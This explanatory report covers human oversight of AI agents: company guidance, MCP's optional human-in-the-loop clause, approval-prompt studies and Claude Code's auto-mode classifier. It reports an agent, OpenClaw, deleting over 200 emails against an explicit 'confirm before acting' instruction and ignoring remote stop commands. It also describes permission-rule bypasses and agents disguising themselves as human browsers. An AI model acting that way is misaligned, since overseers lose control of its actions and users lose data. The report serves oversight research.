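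Guidance differs on who is responsible for an agent's mistakes. Linear states that "An agent cannot be held accountable" and places final responsibility on a human. Its interface shows which user delegated each task. This rule is clear, but it makes the user responsible for mistakes that the product's design may have caused. OpenAI thought that responsibility might depend on the setting. More of it may fall on the doctor when a hospital uses a diagnostic agent, and more on the app's developer when a company sells the same agent to consumers as a personal diagnostic tool. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the burden of oversight now falls almost entirely on users, who mostly lack the means to do it well. OpenAI's approach is harder to apply, but it is fairer to the traveller, who can't inspect how the agent reads dates.

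### What shipped agents do

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which Staufer, Feng and colleagues presented in June 2026, is the best survey of actual products. It covers 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025: twelve chat products, five browser agents and thirteen business platforms. Its results show how often developers document the features that the guidance recommends.

| Feature | What developers documented |
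|---|---|
| Disclosure | 21 of 30 agents had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI |
| Approval | 3 programming agents asked before sensitive operations such as editing files or running commands; 4 browser agents asked only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying |
| Live oversight | 5 offered a "watch mode" for critical actions |
| Stop | 20 had a way to pause or stop; 4 had no documented stop option despite running autonomously |
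| Monitoring | 10 showed detailed traces of actions and reasoning; 6 showed summarised reasoning; 12 offered no usage monitoring, or only notices about usage limits |

Practice departs from the advice most clearly on disclosure. Besides the 21 agents with no documented default, Staufer and colleagues found six that identify themselves to websites as something like an ordinary Chrome browser, which makes them look like human visitors. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because its Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a website verify where they came from. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer says there are no established standards for how agents should behave on the web.

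ChatGPT Agent required the user's approval for sensitive operations such as checkout, while Comet continued on its own once the user had given it a task. A traveller could therefore have had a much better chance of catching a wrong date with ChatGPT Agent than with Comet.

Agents on business platforms can run without the approval that was required when they were designed. HubSpot's Breeze, which companies use to build their own agents, requires approval by default when someone sets up an agent. But agents that start automatically, for example when a database record changes, can run in the background without approval. HubSpot was also one of the four developers with no documented stop option. On some business platforms, the only way to stop one agent is to stop all of them or withdraw the deployment.

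These figures measure what companies document, not how their agents behave. Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and did not test the agents experimentally. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% responded, and the developers of four agents sent substantive comments. An agent might have a stop button that the public information doesn't mention, or its documented stop button might work badly. Developers have also had most of a year to change their products since the survey closed. Still, a customer choosing an agent has to rely on the same public information, and for four of these products it did not show that the customer could stop the agent.

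Logs may also be incomplete. *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, a later report from Partnership on AI, finds that the software frameworks developers use to build agents do not consistently produce the records businesses need to monitor those agents, so showing people a log, as advised, does not help if the framework did not record the action.

Some of the newest guidance covers infrastructure more than user interfaces. According to the trade publication IT Brief UK, Google now advises businesses to route all of an agent's interactions through a gateway that can block policy breaches, and to audit the agent's behaviour in near real time. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) sets out a "capability and authorization profile" to help organisations decide what authority to give an agent. Anthropic asks standards bodies to maintain shared benchmarks, because companies use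 their own methods to test how reliably their agents flag uncertainty and nobody independently verifies the results.

### When advice becomes a contract term

Anthropic imposes some enforceable rules on its customers through its *Usage Policy*, which applies to anyone who uses its products, including companies that build their own agents on its models. Under the policy, consumer-facing agents that communicate directly with outside users "must disclose" that they are AI, at least at the start of each chat or in the product's interface. A business that ignores the policy can lose access to Anthropic's models, whereas there is no penalty for ignoring Linear's nearly identical guideline.

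The policy also requires human review in areas such as law, medicine, credit and employment. A qualified person with the authority to change the AI's recommendation "must meaningfully review" it before anyone delivers it as advice or acts on it. Booking a flight is not among the listed areas, so the policy does not require the travel agent to ask before paying. The policy makes the business that builds or deploys the agent responsible for keeping the agent's actions within the policy.

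| Question | Published guidance for agents | Anthropic's Usage Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | No one | Anyone who uses Anthropic's products |
| In what words? | Mostly "should", "could" and descriptions of good design | "must", for disclosure and qualified review |
| What test? | None that outsiders can apply to most of it | Easy for a disclosure notice, hard for "meaningful" review |
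| Who checks? | The developer, if anyone | Anthropic's Safeguards Team |
| What happens on failure? | Nothing under the guidance itself | A warning, restricted use, or suspension or loss of access |

Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* is a form developers can use to check their own agents, including whether an agent keeps a clear record of its actions. Google doesn't collect the answers, and it disclaims liability for any loss from using the form.

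### Could a regulator enforce a published promise?

The guidance carries no penalties, but companies might face some under consumer law. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions, and it has done so when companies broke promises in their privacy policies. ConductAtlas, a site that analyses company policies, suggests that the commission could also examine what developers claim about their models' autonomy, though this is a commentator's view and not a ruling.

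Under the European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a company can mislead consumers by breaking a code of conduct that it has told them it follows. The commitment must be firm and verifiable, not merely aspirational, and the breach must be likely to affect what the average consumer decides to buy or do.

Most of the guidance would fail that test. Anthropic only "aims" to follow its principles, and Díaz and Olive call theirs an "aspirational framework" in the abstract of Google's paper. Microsoft's line about status being visible at all times sounds firmer, but it is meant for designers, and few people read design principles before choosing an agent.

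Statements about particular products expose companies to much more legal risk than general principles do. Anthropic states that Claude Code must ask before modifying code by default, and anyone with the product can test this. If this were false, a regulator would have a far better case than it could build on "humans should retain control". A published list of actions that always need approval would be more useful to customers, but it would also be easier to enforce against the company that wrote it, which gives companies a motive to keep their principles vague.

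## The Model Context Protocol's human-in-the-loop clause

Companies use "should" loosely in their guidance for agents, but a technical specification can give the word an exact meaning. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format through which AI applications use outside tools. With it, an airline can connect its booking system once instead of separately for each agent. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) reports that Anthropic introduced the protocol in 2024. It now belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation project. The protocol's July 2026 release post reports close to half a billion downloads a month of the main software kits for building on it.

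The specification recommends that a person should always be able to refuse a tool call, but it does not require this.

### One tool call, step by step

An MCP server is a service that offers tools, and an MCP client is the part of the AI application that connects to it. For the Lisbon trip, a purchase might go like this:

1. The client asks the airline's server which tools it has, and the server lists `search_flights` and `buy_ticket`.
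2. The model chooses `buy_ticket` and fills in the details.
3. The client sends the request to the server.
4. The server charges the stored card and returns a confirmation.
5. The client passes the confirmation to the model, which moves on to the hotel.

Simplified, the request in step 3 looks like this:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "buy_ticket",
    "arguments": { "to": "Lisbon", "date": "2027-03-12", "price_eur": 412 }
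  }
}
```

The best time to ask the traveller for approval is between steps 2 and 3, when the client has all the details but has not yet sent anything. The request has no standard field for recording approval, so the server receives the same message whether or not the client asked.

Instead of charging the card in step 4, the server can also reply with a request for confirmation. The client then shows the request to the traveller and resends the original call with the answer. Before July 2026 this required a connection that stayed open, which made it impractical for some services. Inian Parameshwaran of Supabase, a database company, welcomed the change because Supabase's tools could now get the user's confirmation before running a query that deletes data. An airline could use the same method to confirm every non-refundable sale, but it would have to trust the client to pass on the traveller's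 actual answer.

### The clause and its revisions

According to the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* page, there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse tool calls. Applications SHOULD also make clear which tools the model can use, show when it uses one, and present confirmation prompts.

The clause is less precise than it looks. "Paying €412 in 30 seconds. Cancel?" lets the traveller refuse, but Baum and Laux would call it a switch and not count the traveller as "in the loop". The recommended confirmation prompts suggest that the drafters meant a gate. But the security advice on the same page recommends confirmation only for "sensitive operations" and doesn't define them, which leaves the same gap as the companies' guidance.

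The clause has the same wording in the Model Context Protocol's November 2024 version and in its revisions of November 2025 and 28 July 2026. The July revision changed much else, including how clients and servers exchange messages, but *Key Changes* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the official list of changes, does not mention the clause.

The overview page of the Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) sounds much stricter. It states that "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", where a host is the AI application. But the same page gives requirement words their technical meaning only when they are in capitals, and this "must" is in lower case. The *Specification* also concedes there that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". A draft of the next overview keeps the sentence, with "must" still in lower case. Someone who read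 only the overview could easily think that consent was compulsory.

### What SHOULD allows

MCP takes its requirement words from RFC 2119, Bradner's memo for internet specifications. A developer has to follow every MUST, can depart from a SHOULD for a good reason after weighing the consequences, and can choose whether to follow a MAY.

Suppose a developer builds a client that runs every tool without asking the user. At first its only tool searches timetables, and the client runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes can do little damage, so the developer decides that prompts would add nothing. This client conforms to the clause, and the developer's reasoning is common. The protocol's maintainers wrote in a March blog post that developers of autonomous agents treat confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxing instead (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

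The developer then adds `buy_ticket` and leaves the prompts off. The sandbox is no longer a good reason to omit them, because it can't reverse a card payment. The client might still conform if the developer has weighed the new risk and found another reason, such as a €600 card limit and free cancellation. If the developer never considered that risk, the client does not conform.

Nobody outside the company can tell these cases apart, because RFC 2119 does not require developers to record or disclose their reasons. MCP could require client developers to publish their reasons for skipping approval so that customers could check them.

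### The parallel clause on sampling

Sampling lets a server use the client's AI model. For example, an airline without its own model could ask the traveller's model to summarise its fare rules. The Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026) page states, in almost the same clause as for tools, that there SHOULD always be a human in the loop who can refuse the request. Applications SHOULD also let the user edit the prompt before the model receives it and review the answer before the server receives it. The November 2025 revision has the same clause.

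This can require the user to review many steps. In the page's example, a server requests the weather in Paris and London, and the user must give four approvals, one each for the initial request, the model's tool calls, the follow-up request and the final answer.

The July 2026 revision deprecated sampling. It still works and will stay in the specification for at least twelve months, but new software SHOULD NOT adopt it. The proposal for this change lists human approval among the features that made sampling complex to build and so contributed to its low adoption. Servers that need a model can connect directly to a model provider instead.

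The proposal describes this as a net gain for security, because a hostile server could use sampling to manipulate the user's model or extract data. The argument is reasonable, but the replacement weakens oversight. If the airline's server calls a model directly, the traveller's client never handles the prompt and can't show it to anyone.

### What the same documents make mandatory

MCP's authorization rules are much firmer than its human-in-the-loop clause. Authorization establishes that a client may use a server, usually with a token that works like a temporary key. Supporting it is optional, and developers who support it over the web SHOULD, not MUST, follow the official rules. But the 2025 version of those rules contains many absolute requirements. Servers MUST check that a token was issued for them and MUST answer an invalid or expired one with a 401 error, the web's standard code for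 a failed login. Clients MUST NOT put tokens in a web address, where they could leak.

The Model Context Protocol's 2026 authorization rules still require a token check, and the July revision added other requirements, such as a ban on reusing a client's credentials with a different authorization service. Under these rules, a valid token shows that the traveller gave the client access to an airline account, perhaps months ago, but not that the traveller wants the ticket.

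The Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) page, which covers servers' questions to users, makes several interface features mandatory. Clients MUST show which server is asking and MUST offer clear ways to decline or cancel. Before opening a web page at a server's request, they MUST display the page's domain and get the user's consent. These requirements count against the idea that MCP regulates messages between machines and leaves the user interface to developers, even though the elicitation and tools pages both state that the protocol "does not mandate any specific user interaction model".

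If the airline for the Lisbon trip needs the traveller's card number, its server has to send the traveller to a web page, and the client must ask before opening it. Oddly, once the airline has stored the card, the client can call `buy_ticket` and spend €412 without asking.

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* set stricter requirements for clients that offer one-click installation of a server on the user's computer. Such a client MUST show the exact command it is about to run, without shortening it, and MUST get explicit approval.

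MCP requires a consent dialog for installing a server but not for each tool call, probably because people rarely install servers. An agent may call tools hundreds of times a day, and a mandatory prompt for each call would cause approval fatigue. This is a good argument against a MUST for every tool call, but it doesn't rule out a MUST for purchases.

### What the project can test

The Model Context Protocol's maintainers have an automated suite that tests whether software conforms to the specification. Under the protocol's rules, a new feature that changes observable behaviour needs tests before it can become final. Carleton (2026), a core maintainer who works at Anthropic, describes the July revision as the first subject to this requirement.

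"Observable" means another machine can detect the behaviour, for example from messages or error codes. A test can send a server an expired token and check for the 401 error. The rule allows exclusions for requirements about what a client displays to its user. Failing a SHOULD requirement produces only a warning. The rule is not retroactive, so nobody has to write a test for the older clause on tool calls.

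A human tester could do better by using the application and checking whether a prompt appears. That wouldn't show whether users read the prompt, but this is no reason to leave the prompt optional. RFC 2119 allows mandatory language to limit behaviour that could cause harm, as well as to make software work together. Its example of harm is software that resends data too often, and an unwanted payment seems at least as serious.

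Failing the tests can have consequences only for the software kits. Under the Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers*, an official kit must pass every applicable required test to reach the top tier and 80% of them to reach the second. It can drop a tier if tests fail continuously for four weeks. The tiers don't cover the finished applications that travellers use. In a September 2026 talk, Carleton introduced hosted tests that developers can run on deployed clients and servers. These would extend testing to finished products, but a test that checks only messages still could not detect a missing prompt.

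### Proposals to strengthen oversight

The main proposals in the project's public discussions concern labels for tools and would not change the clause itself. A server can already label a tool as read-only or destructive, among other things, and clients mostly use these labels to decide when to ask for confirmation. Clients should assume that an unlabeled tool changes things and may be destructive.

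These labels don't describe purchases well. "Destructive" contrasts with "additive", and buying a ticket adds a booking, so an honest airline could label `buy_ticket` as non-destructive. None of the current labels means "spends money" or "cannot be undone".

A dishonest server could also label a harmful tool as read-only. When the project first discussed labels, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a label it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all labels from untrusted servers. The project compromised by calling every label a hint, which clients MUST treat as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server.

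By March 2026, five proposals for new labels or closely related features were open. Jonathan Hefner, a maintainer, commented on an early draft of one that it was unclear "exactly how a client would behave differently" because of the labels. In the March post, the maintainers ask whether each proposal is "a hint or a contract". They argue that if safety depends on a label being true, developers should enforce the rule through access controls or the software that runs the tool.

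One idea in that post would make approval depend on what the agent has already done. The programmer Simon Willison warns of a "lethal trifecta", in which an agent can read private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can send information out. A commenter on Willison's newsletter suggested that once an agent has read untrusted content, any action that could leak data should be blocked or require explicit approval. The travel agent could then search for flights freely, but after reading a hotel's website it would have to ask before sending an email. This would put approval prompts where the risk of data theft is highest, but it would not help if the agent simply got the conference date wrong.

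As the maintainers describe them, none of the five proposals would change the clause's SHOULD to MUST. The protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, adopted in April 2026 for a group that studies the labels, lists the labels' relationship to "human-in-the-loop requirements" as an open question. The group can only make recommendations. Agreement may also be difficult because, according to the March post, businesses that adopt MCP want more labels, while developers of autonomous agents barely notice the existing ones.

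A mandatory rule would probably have to be narrow. It could, for example, require clients to ask the user before any purchase unless the user has turned off the prompt for that tool. The project would first need a label for tools that make purchases, and clients would need to assume that unlabelled tools might make them.

### Who can enforce the clause

| Question | Answer for the clause on tool calls |
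|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Developers who claim that their software conforms to MCP |
| In what words? | "SHOULD", which permits exceptions for considered reasons |
| What test? | None for whether a client asks, or whether its developer had a good reason not to |
| Who checks? | No one has to check finished applications; the project assesses only the official software kits |
| What happens on failure? | Nothing under the protocol; the client can still connect and call tools |

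The clause is more precise than most company guidance because its main verb, SHOULD, has a published definition. It is no easier to enforce, however, unless a customer's contract changes that SHOULD to a MUST.

The tools page cites no design guideline, and the clause's origin can't be traced from its wording because the idea that a person should be able to refuse an action is too common.

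## Approval prompts in coding agents

Guidance for agents relies heavily on asking a person to approve risky actions. Coding agents offer the best test of whether this prevents harm, because they ask often and Anthropic has published data on how users answer. So far the results are poor. In one experiment, fewer than one in seven of the 1,053 paid testers shown a dangerous command refused it.

### What the user sees

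A coding agent edits files and runs commands, the typed instructions that make a computer do things such as test a program or delete a folder. In Claude Code's Manual mode, a fixed set of read-only commands runs without a prompt, but most others need permission. Anthropic's documentation shows a typical prompt. It gives a short description ("Run the test suite") and the exact command, `npm test`, then offers four options:

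- Yes
- Yes, and don't ask again for `npm test` commands
- Yes, and switch to auto mode, in which an automated check reviews actions instead of the user
- No

Three of the four options let the command run, and two of those also reduce the number of later prompts, so a user in a hurry can easily stop the prompts. A user who refuses can type a reason, which the agent receives before it continues.

Even the exact command may not be enough for a user to judge the action. For example, `npm test` runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "test", and the prompt looks the same even if the agent has just changed that script.

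### How users answer

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's approval prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them, which suggests that they read plans more closely, though some of those rejections probably meant only that the user wanted something different.

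Many actions run without a prompt. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands in advance. These rules often covered Python or another language interpreter, which can run almost anything, so Anthropic considers such rules practically equivalent to allowing every command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

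*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* reports Anthropic's analysis of millions of interactions with its agents. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. In Baum and Laux's terms, they relied less on a gate (approving actions beforehand) and more on a switch (stopping the agent while it works). This may be reasonable, since it lets them save their attention for the moments that seem to need it, but the figures don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

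Developers also supervise agents before and after the work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, distinguishes between setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it run and reviewing the result. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports that how closely people watch depends on risk, complexity, trust and time pressure. One practitioner in the study felt that following an agent's reasoning too closely would turn them from a user of AI into "more of a maintainer of AI".

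### One dangerous command

Anthropic hired the 1,053 testers for its experiment through a research vendor. The testers worked with Claude Code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran.

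Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Auto mode's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused 6 commands that the check had allowed, leaving 110 that got past both. Adding a human reviewer to the automated check would therefore have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after fifty or more prompts. Approval fatigue could explain the difference, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who got through fifty prompts may have clicked through them faster from the start.

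The main result calls for caution too, because the testers had no code of their own to lose, and developers working on a real project might pay more attention. Anthropic also benefits from the conclusion, since auto mode lets its agents work longer without interruption. But the gap is too large for moderately more careful reviewers to close.

### Two hundred prompts a day

The approval rate reveals little about safety unless we also know what share of harmful prompts the developer refuses. Suppose a developer approves 97% of prompts and, to use invented numbers, gets 200 a day, one of which is harmful. The developer refuses six prompts a day. If those refusals are random, the chance that they include the harmful prompt is 6/200, or 3%. But a developer with the same approval rate could also refuse the harmful prompt every time.

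The table shows what different catch rates would mean over 20 working days, with one harmful action each day.

| Arrangement | Chance of stopping each harmful action | Expected number that get through in 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals at random, 3% of prompts | 3% | 19.4 |
| Catch rate of Anthropic's testers after fifty prompts | 5% | 19.0 |
| Overall catch rate of Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | 17.3 |
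| Only 20 prompts a day (invented: the harmful one is among them 90% of the time, and the reviewer catches half of those) | 45% | 11.0 |
| Auto mode's rate in the same experiment | 89% | 2.2 |

Even at 89%, the chance of getting through all 20 days without a harmful action is about 10%. Real agents presumably attempt serious harm much less often than once a day, but rare attempts are harder for a reviewer to catch, as Bainbridge's process operators found.

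Reading 200 prompts a day carefully, at 30 seconds each, would also take 100 minutes. Approving prompts without reading them carefully is a fairly predictable response to that workload, and a warning to read more carefully won't change it.

### Mistakes that look fine

A clearly dangerous command is easy for a reviewer to spot because the evidence is in the prompt. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied a harder case, in which the agent's work looks finished but contains a mistake.

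The researchers asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but contained a silent defect, such as a missed requirement. The researchers had told participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

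Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 usable attempts (39%). In 34 of the 43 attempts where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, so an "Are you sure?" prompt would not have helped much.

The people who found the defects took longer, 10.8 minutes on average compared with 5.8 for the others, and spent more of that time without typing. Programming skill also seemed to matter. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, although the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

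A visible failure may make people more careful, but not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had just six people, so this needs repeating, but it fits how several people in the researchers' earlier interviews described their habits. One said that finding a citation to a non-existent article had "snapped me out of it".

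### Changing the interface

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tried to help people find an agent's mistakes by redesigning the record of its work. They used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that browses the web, lets users edit its plan and asks for approval before irreversible actions.

The first of their three studies, each with twelve participants, tested the existing interface. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer, even though participants could watch the agent, read its steps and intervene. In another task, a participant ordering food believed a log entry that three items were in the cart, although the browser showed two.

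The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process and the most with a list of the task's requirements. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. Approving a sensible plan could mislead people in the same way.

For the third study, the researchers built a new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors about two-thirds of a standard deviation faster, but their accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest improvement in accuracy, but the rise in misplaced confidence resembles the effect Li and colleagues feared explanations would have.

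Supervision sometimes helps. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports an experiment on website designs that manipulate users. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising an agent. But they also focused on the path the agent chose and noticed less of the rest of the page. Eight participants described switching between the agent's plan and its live actions, and they often missed actions as the screen changed.

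### Approvals by people who don't write code

Most users of a travel agent like the one in the Lisbon example will not be programmers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

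One group approved every action. In the second, an AI model allowed some actions and passed the rest, including all seven that overreached, to the user. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

| Arrangement | Average prompts per person | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
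| Automated review first | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Rules set in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People in this study did better than Anthropic's testers, probably because the prompts described each action in plain language and the study took only about eleven minutes. Still, about a third of those who had to approve every action let the assistant buy the lounge pass.

The result for rules is surprising, but it is only limited evidence against Baum and Laux's suggestion that limits set in advance may remain workable, because participants mostly did not set limits. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions when the assistant asked. "Never" worked every time, but they chose it only 16 times. Yan extended recruitment for the rules group after the initial random assignment, and the designs differed in several ways, so the study does not establish why that group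 approved so much.

Removing eight harmless prompts did not make people better at judging the ten that remained (second row of the table), a result relevant to proposals that agents ask for approval less often. An eleven-minute session may be too short to produce much fatigue, so fewer prompts might help more over a full working day, but this study provides no evidence of that.

### Overseers who reject good advice

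Oversight can fail even when people do not approve too much. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment for the European Commission's research centre with professionals who were quite willing to overrule an AI (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The AI only made recommendations, so it was not an agent.

The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do an arithmetic task and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. They used the results to train two kinds of AI model to predict how applicants would perform. The "generic" models used gender and nationality among their inputs, and the "fair" models did not. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs, with a fair AI, a generic AI or no AI. Those with an AI saw its grades for each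 applicant and knew whether it was fair or generic. Each professional earned money based on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, but they followed neither closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the recommendation.

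The advice still influenced them. Without AI, they tended to favour women. With the fair AI this tendency disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women and Italians instead. Their own preferences also affected their choices in every group. Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that they had found algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, rather than the automation bias that Article 14 of the EU AI Act mentions.

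Frequent refusals are therefore no better evidence of good oversight than frequent approvals. Good oversight depends on whether people refuse the right things. In follow-up interviews, participants asked for more guidance on when to override. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, recommends moving from reliance on individual overseers to a system that also includes clear guidelines, feedback and monitoring of results.

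### "Confirm before acting"

Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment and safety at Meta, tried the open-source agent OpenClaw on a low-stakes test inbox, where it behaved well for weeks. According to TechBriefly (2026), Yue then connected it to a larger, real inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". In February 2026, the agent deleted more than 200 emails without waiting for Yue's approval.

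Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots in which Yue ordered the agent to stop by instant message, without success. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," wrote Yue, who had to run to the computer that hosted the agent. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) also records repeated failed attempts to stop it remotely. Fortune (2026) quotes Yue's summary of the episode: "Nothing humbles you like telling your OpenClaw, 'Confirm before acting'" and then watching it delete your inbox. These accounts rest largely on Yue's own posts, but Yue had little reason to invent an embarrassing mistake.

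According to LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error*, the failure happened during "compaction", which shortens the record of a long conversation to fit within the model's limits. If the shortened version leaves out an instruction, the model no longer has it. A small test inbox might never trigger compaction, which would explain why weeks of good behaviour did not predict the failure.

### A request and a limit

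The main lesson of the incident, according to Yan, is that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary. Yue asked the model to wait, but nothing outside the model prevented it from deleting emails. Claude Code's documentation likewise distinguishes instructions, which influence what the model tries to do, from permission rules, which the surrounding software enforces whatever the model tries. Anthropic states that a "deny" rule blocks matching actions in every mode, including the mode that otherwise skips permission prompts.

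The five questions show the difference, this time with the agent as the party to be bound.

| Question | "Ask before deleting", typed as an instruction | A rule that blocks the delete tool |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | No one; it influences the model | The agent, wherever the rule applies |
| In what words? | Ordinary language | A pattern that software can match |
| What test? | The model's own interpretation | Whether the action matches the pattern |
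| Who checks? | No one, before the action runs | The software, before each action |
| What happens on failure? | The agent deletes the emails | The software refuses the action |

An approval prompt combines the two. Software can guarantee that the agent waits for an answer, but it can't guarantee a considered one.

Enforced rules also have gaps. A Claude Code rule against commands that begin with `git push`, which uploads code, does not match `git -C . push`, which can do the same thing. Anthropic warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary" around the program and recommends a sandbox when the limit has to hold. Rules about consequences are easier for ordinary users to understand, but software then has to work out which tools have which consequences. When Yan tested an AI classifier for this job, simulated "never" rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have blocked.

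A user's rule also doesn't bind the company that makes the agent. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from Manual mode to auto mode, except for users who had chosen another default. Users can switch back, but Anthropic didn't need anyone's permission to change the default.

### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that approval prompts are part of a deeper problem in which "oversight degrades the overseer." In their account, agents give people more to supervise than they can follow, so people resort to shortcuts such as trusting fluent explanations. The skills needed to spot mistakes also decay from disuse, as Bainbridge warned, and beginners may never acquire them.

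The third step is a feedback loop. Developers often treat people's approvals as a sign that an agent did well, including in training. A tired overseer approves confident summaries that are easy to skim, so training may favour agents that produce them. Those summaries then make careful review even less likely. This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever approval is easier to measure than correctness.

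The evidence for the first step is good, and Anthropic's experiment adds to it. The evidence for lasting skill loss among people who use agents is weaker. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programming skill helped people catch defects, so losing it would matter, but frequent users of agents did no worse than others. Following the same developers over months would test this much better. Mitchell and colleagues present the feedback loop as a potential risk and don't show that it has occurred in a deployed agent.

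They propose six groups of remedies:

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation |
| Decision design | The agent finishes a unit of work, then shows all its changes together |
| Behavioural monitoring | Employers plant known errors, called canaries, to see whether overseers catch them |
| Training and exercises | Overseers regularly do the work without AI |
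| Workload and scheduling | Overseers take enforced breaks and rotate between tasks |
| Role design | The person who approves an output does not benefit from its approval |

Canaries are the most useful of these, because they measure the catch rate directly. Anthropic's dangerous command was in effect a canary, and a company could run the same test on its own staff. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse to judge performance. Several of the other remedies also need an employer, because someone booking a family holiday has no colleague to rotate with and can't be separated from the benefits of the booking.

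One objection they consider is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks people to authorise actions within a plan already under way. The *Looks Fine to Me* experiment gives the objection some support. After participants saw the results of their first three tasks, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may account for some of the increase, and participants' confidence did not become more accurate. But ordinary approval prompts give no such feedback, so users may have little chance to adapt.

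Mitchell and colleagues argue that better explanations and logs are necessary but not enough to solve the problem, because users rarely study them in detail and explanations can increase misplaced trust. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' results support this view.

### Fewer prompts and automated checks

Another response to approval fatigue is to ask people less and let software do more of the checking. Mitchell and colleagues include versions of both ideas among their remedies, so the disagreement is mostly about how much to rely on the person who still reviews the agent's actions. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, divided the work between the user and software according to risk. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, it asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required active supervision on sensitive sites such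 as email, and refused some high-risk tasks entirely, a safeguard that doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

Claude Code's auto mode goes further and replaces most prompts with a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow each action. Read-only actions and edits inside the project skip the classifier. For other actions, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the software brings the user back in.

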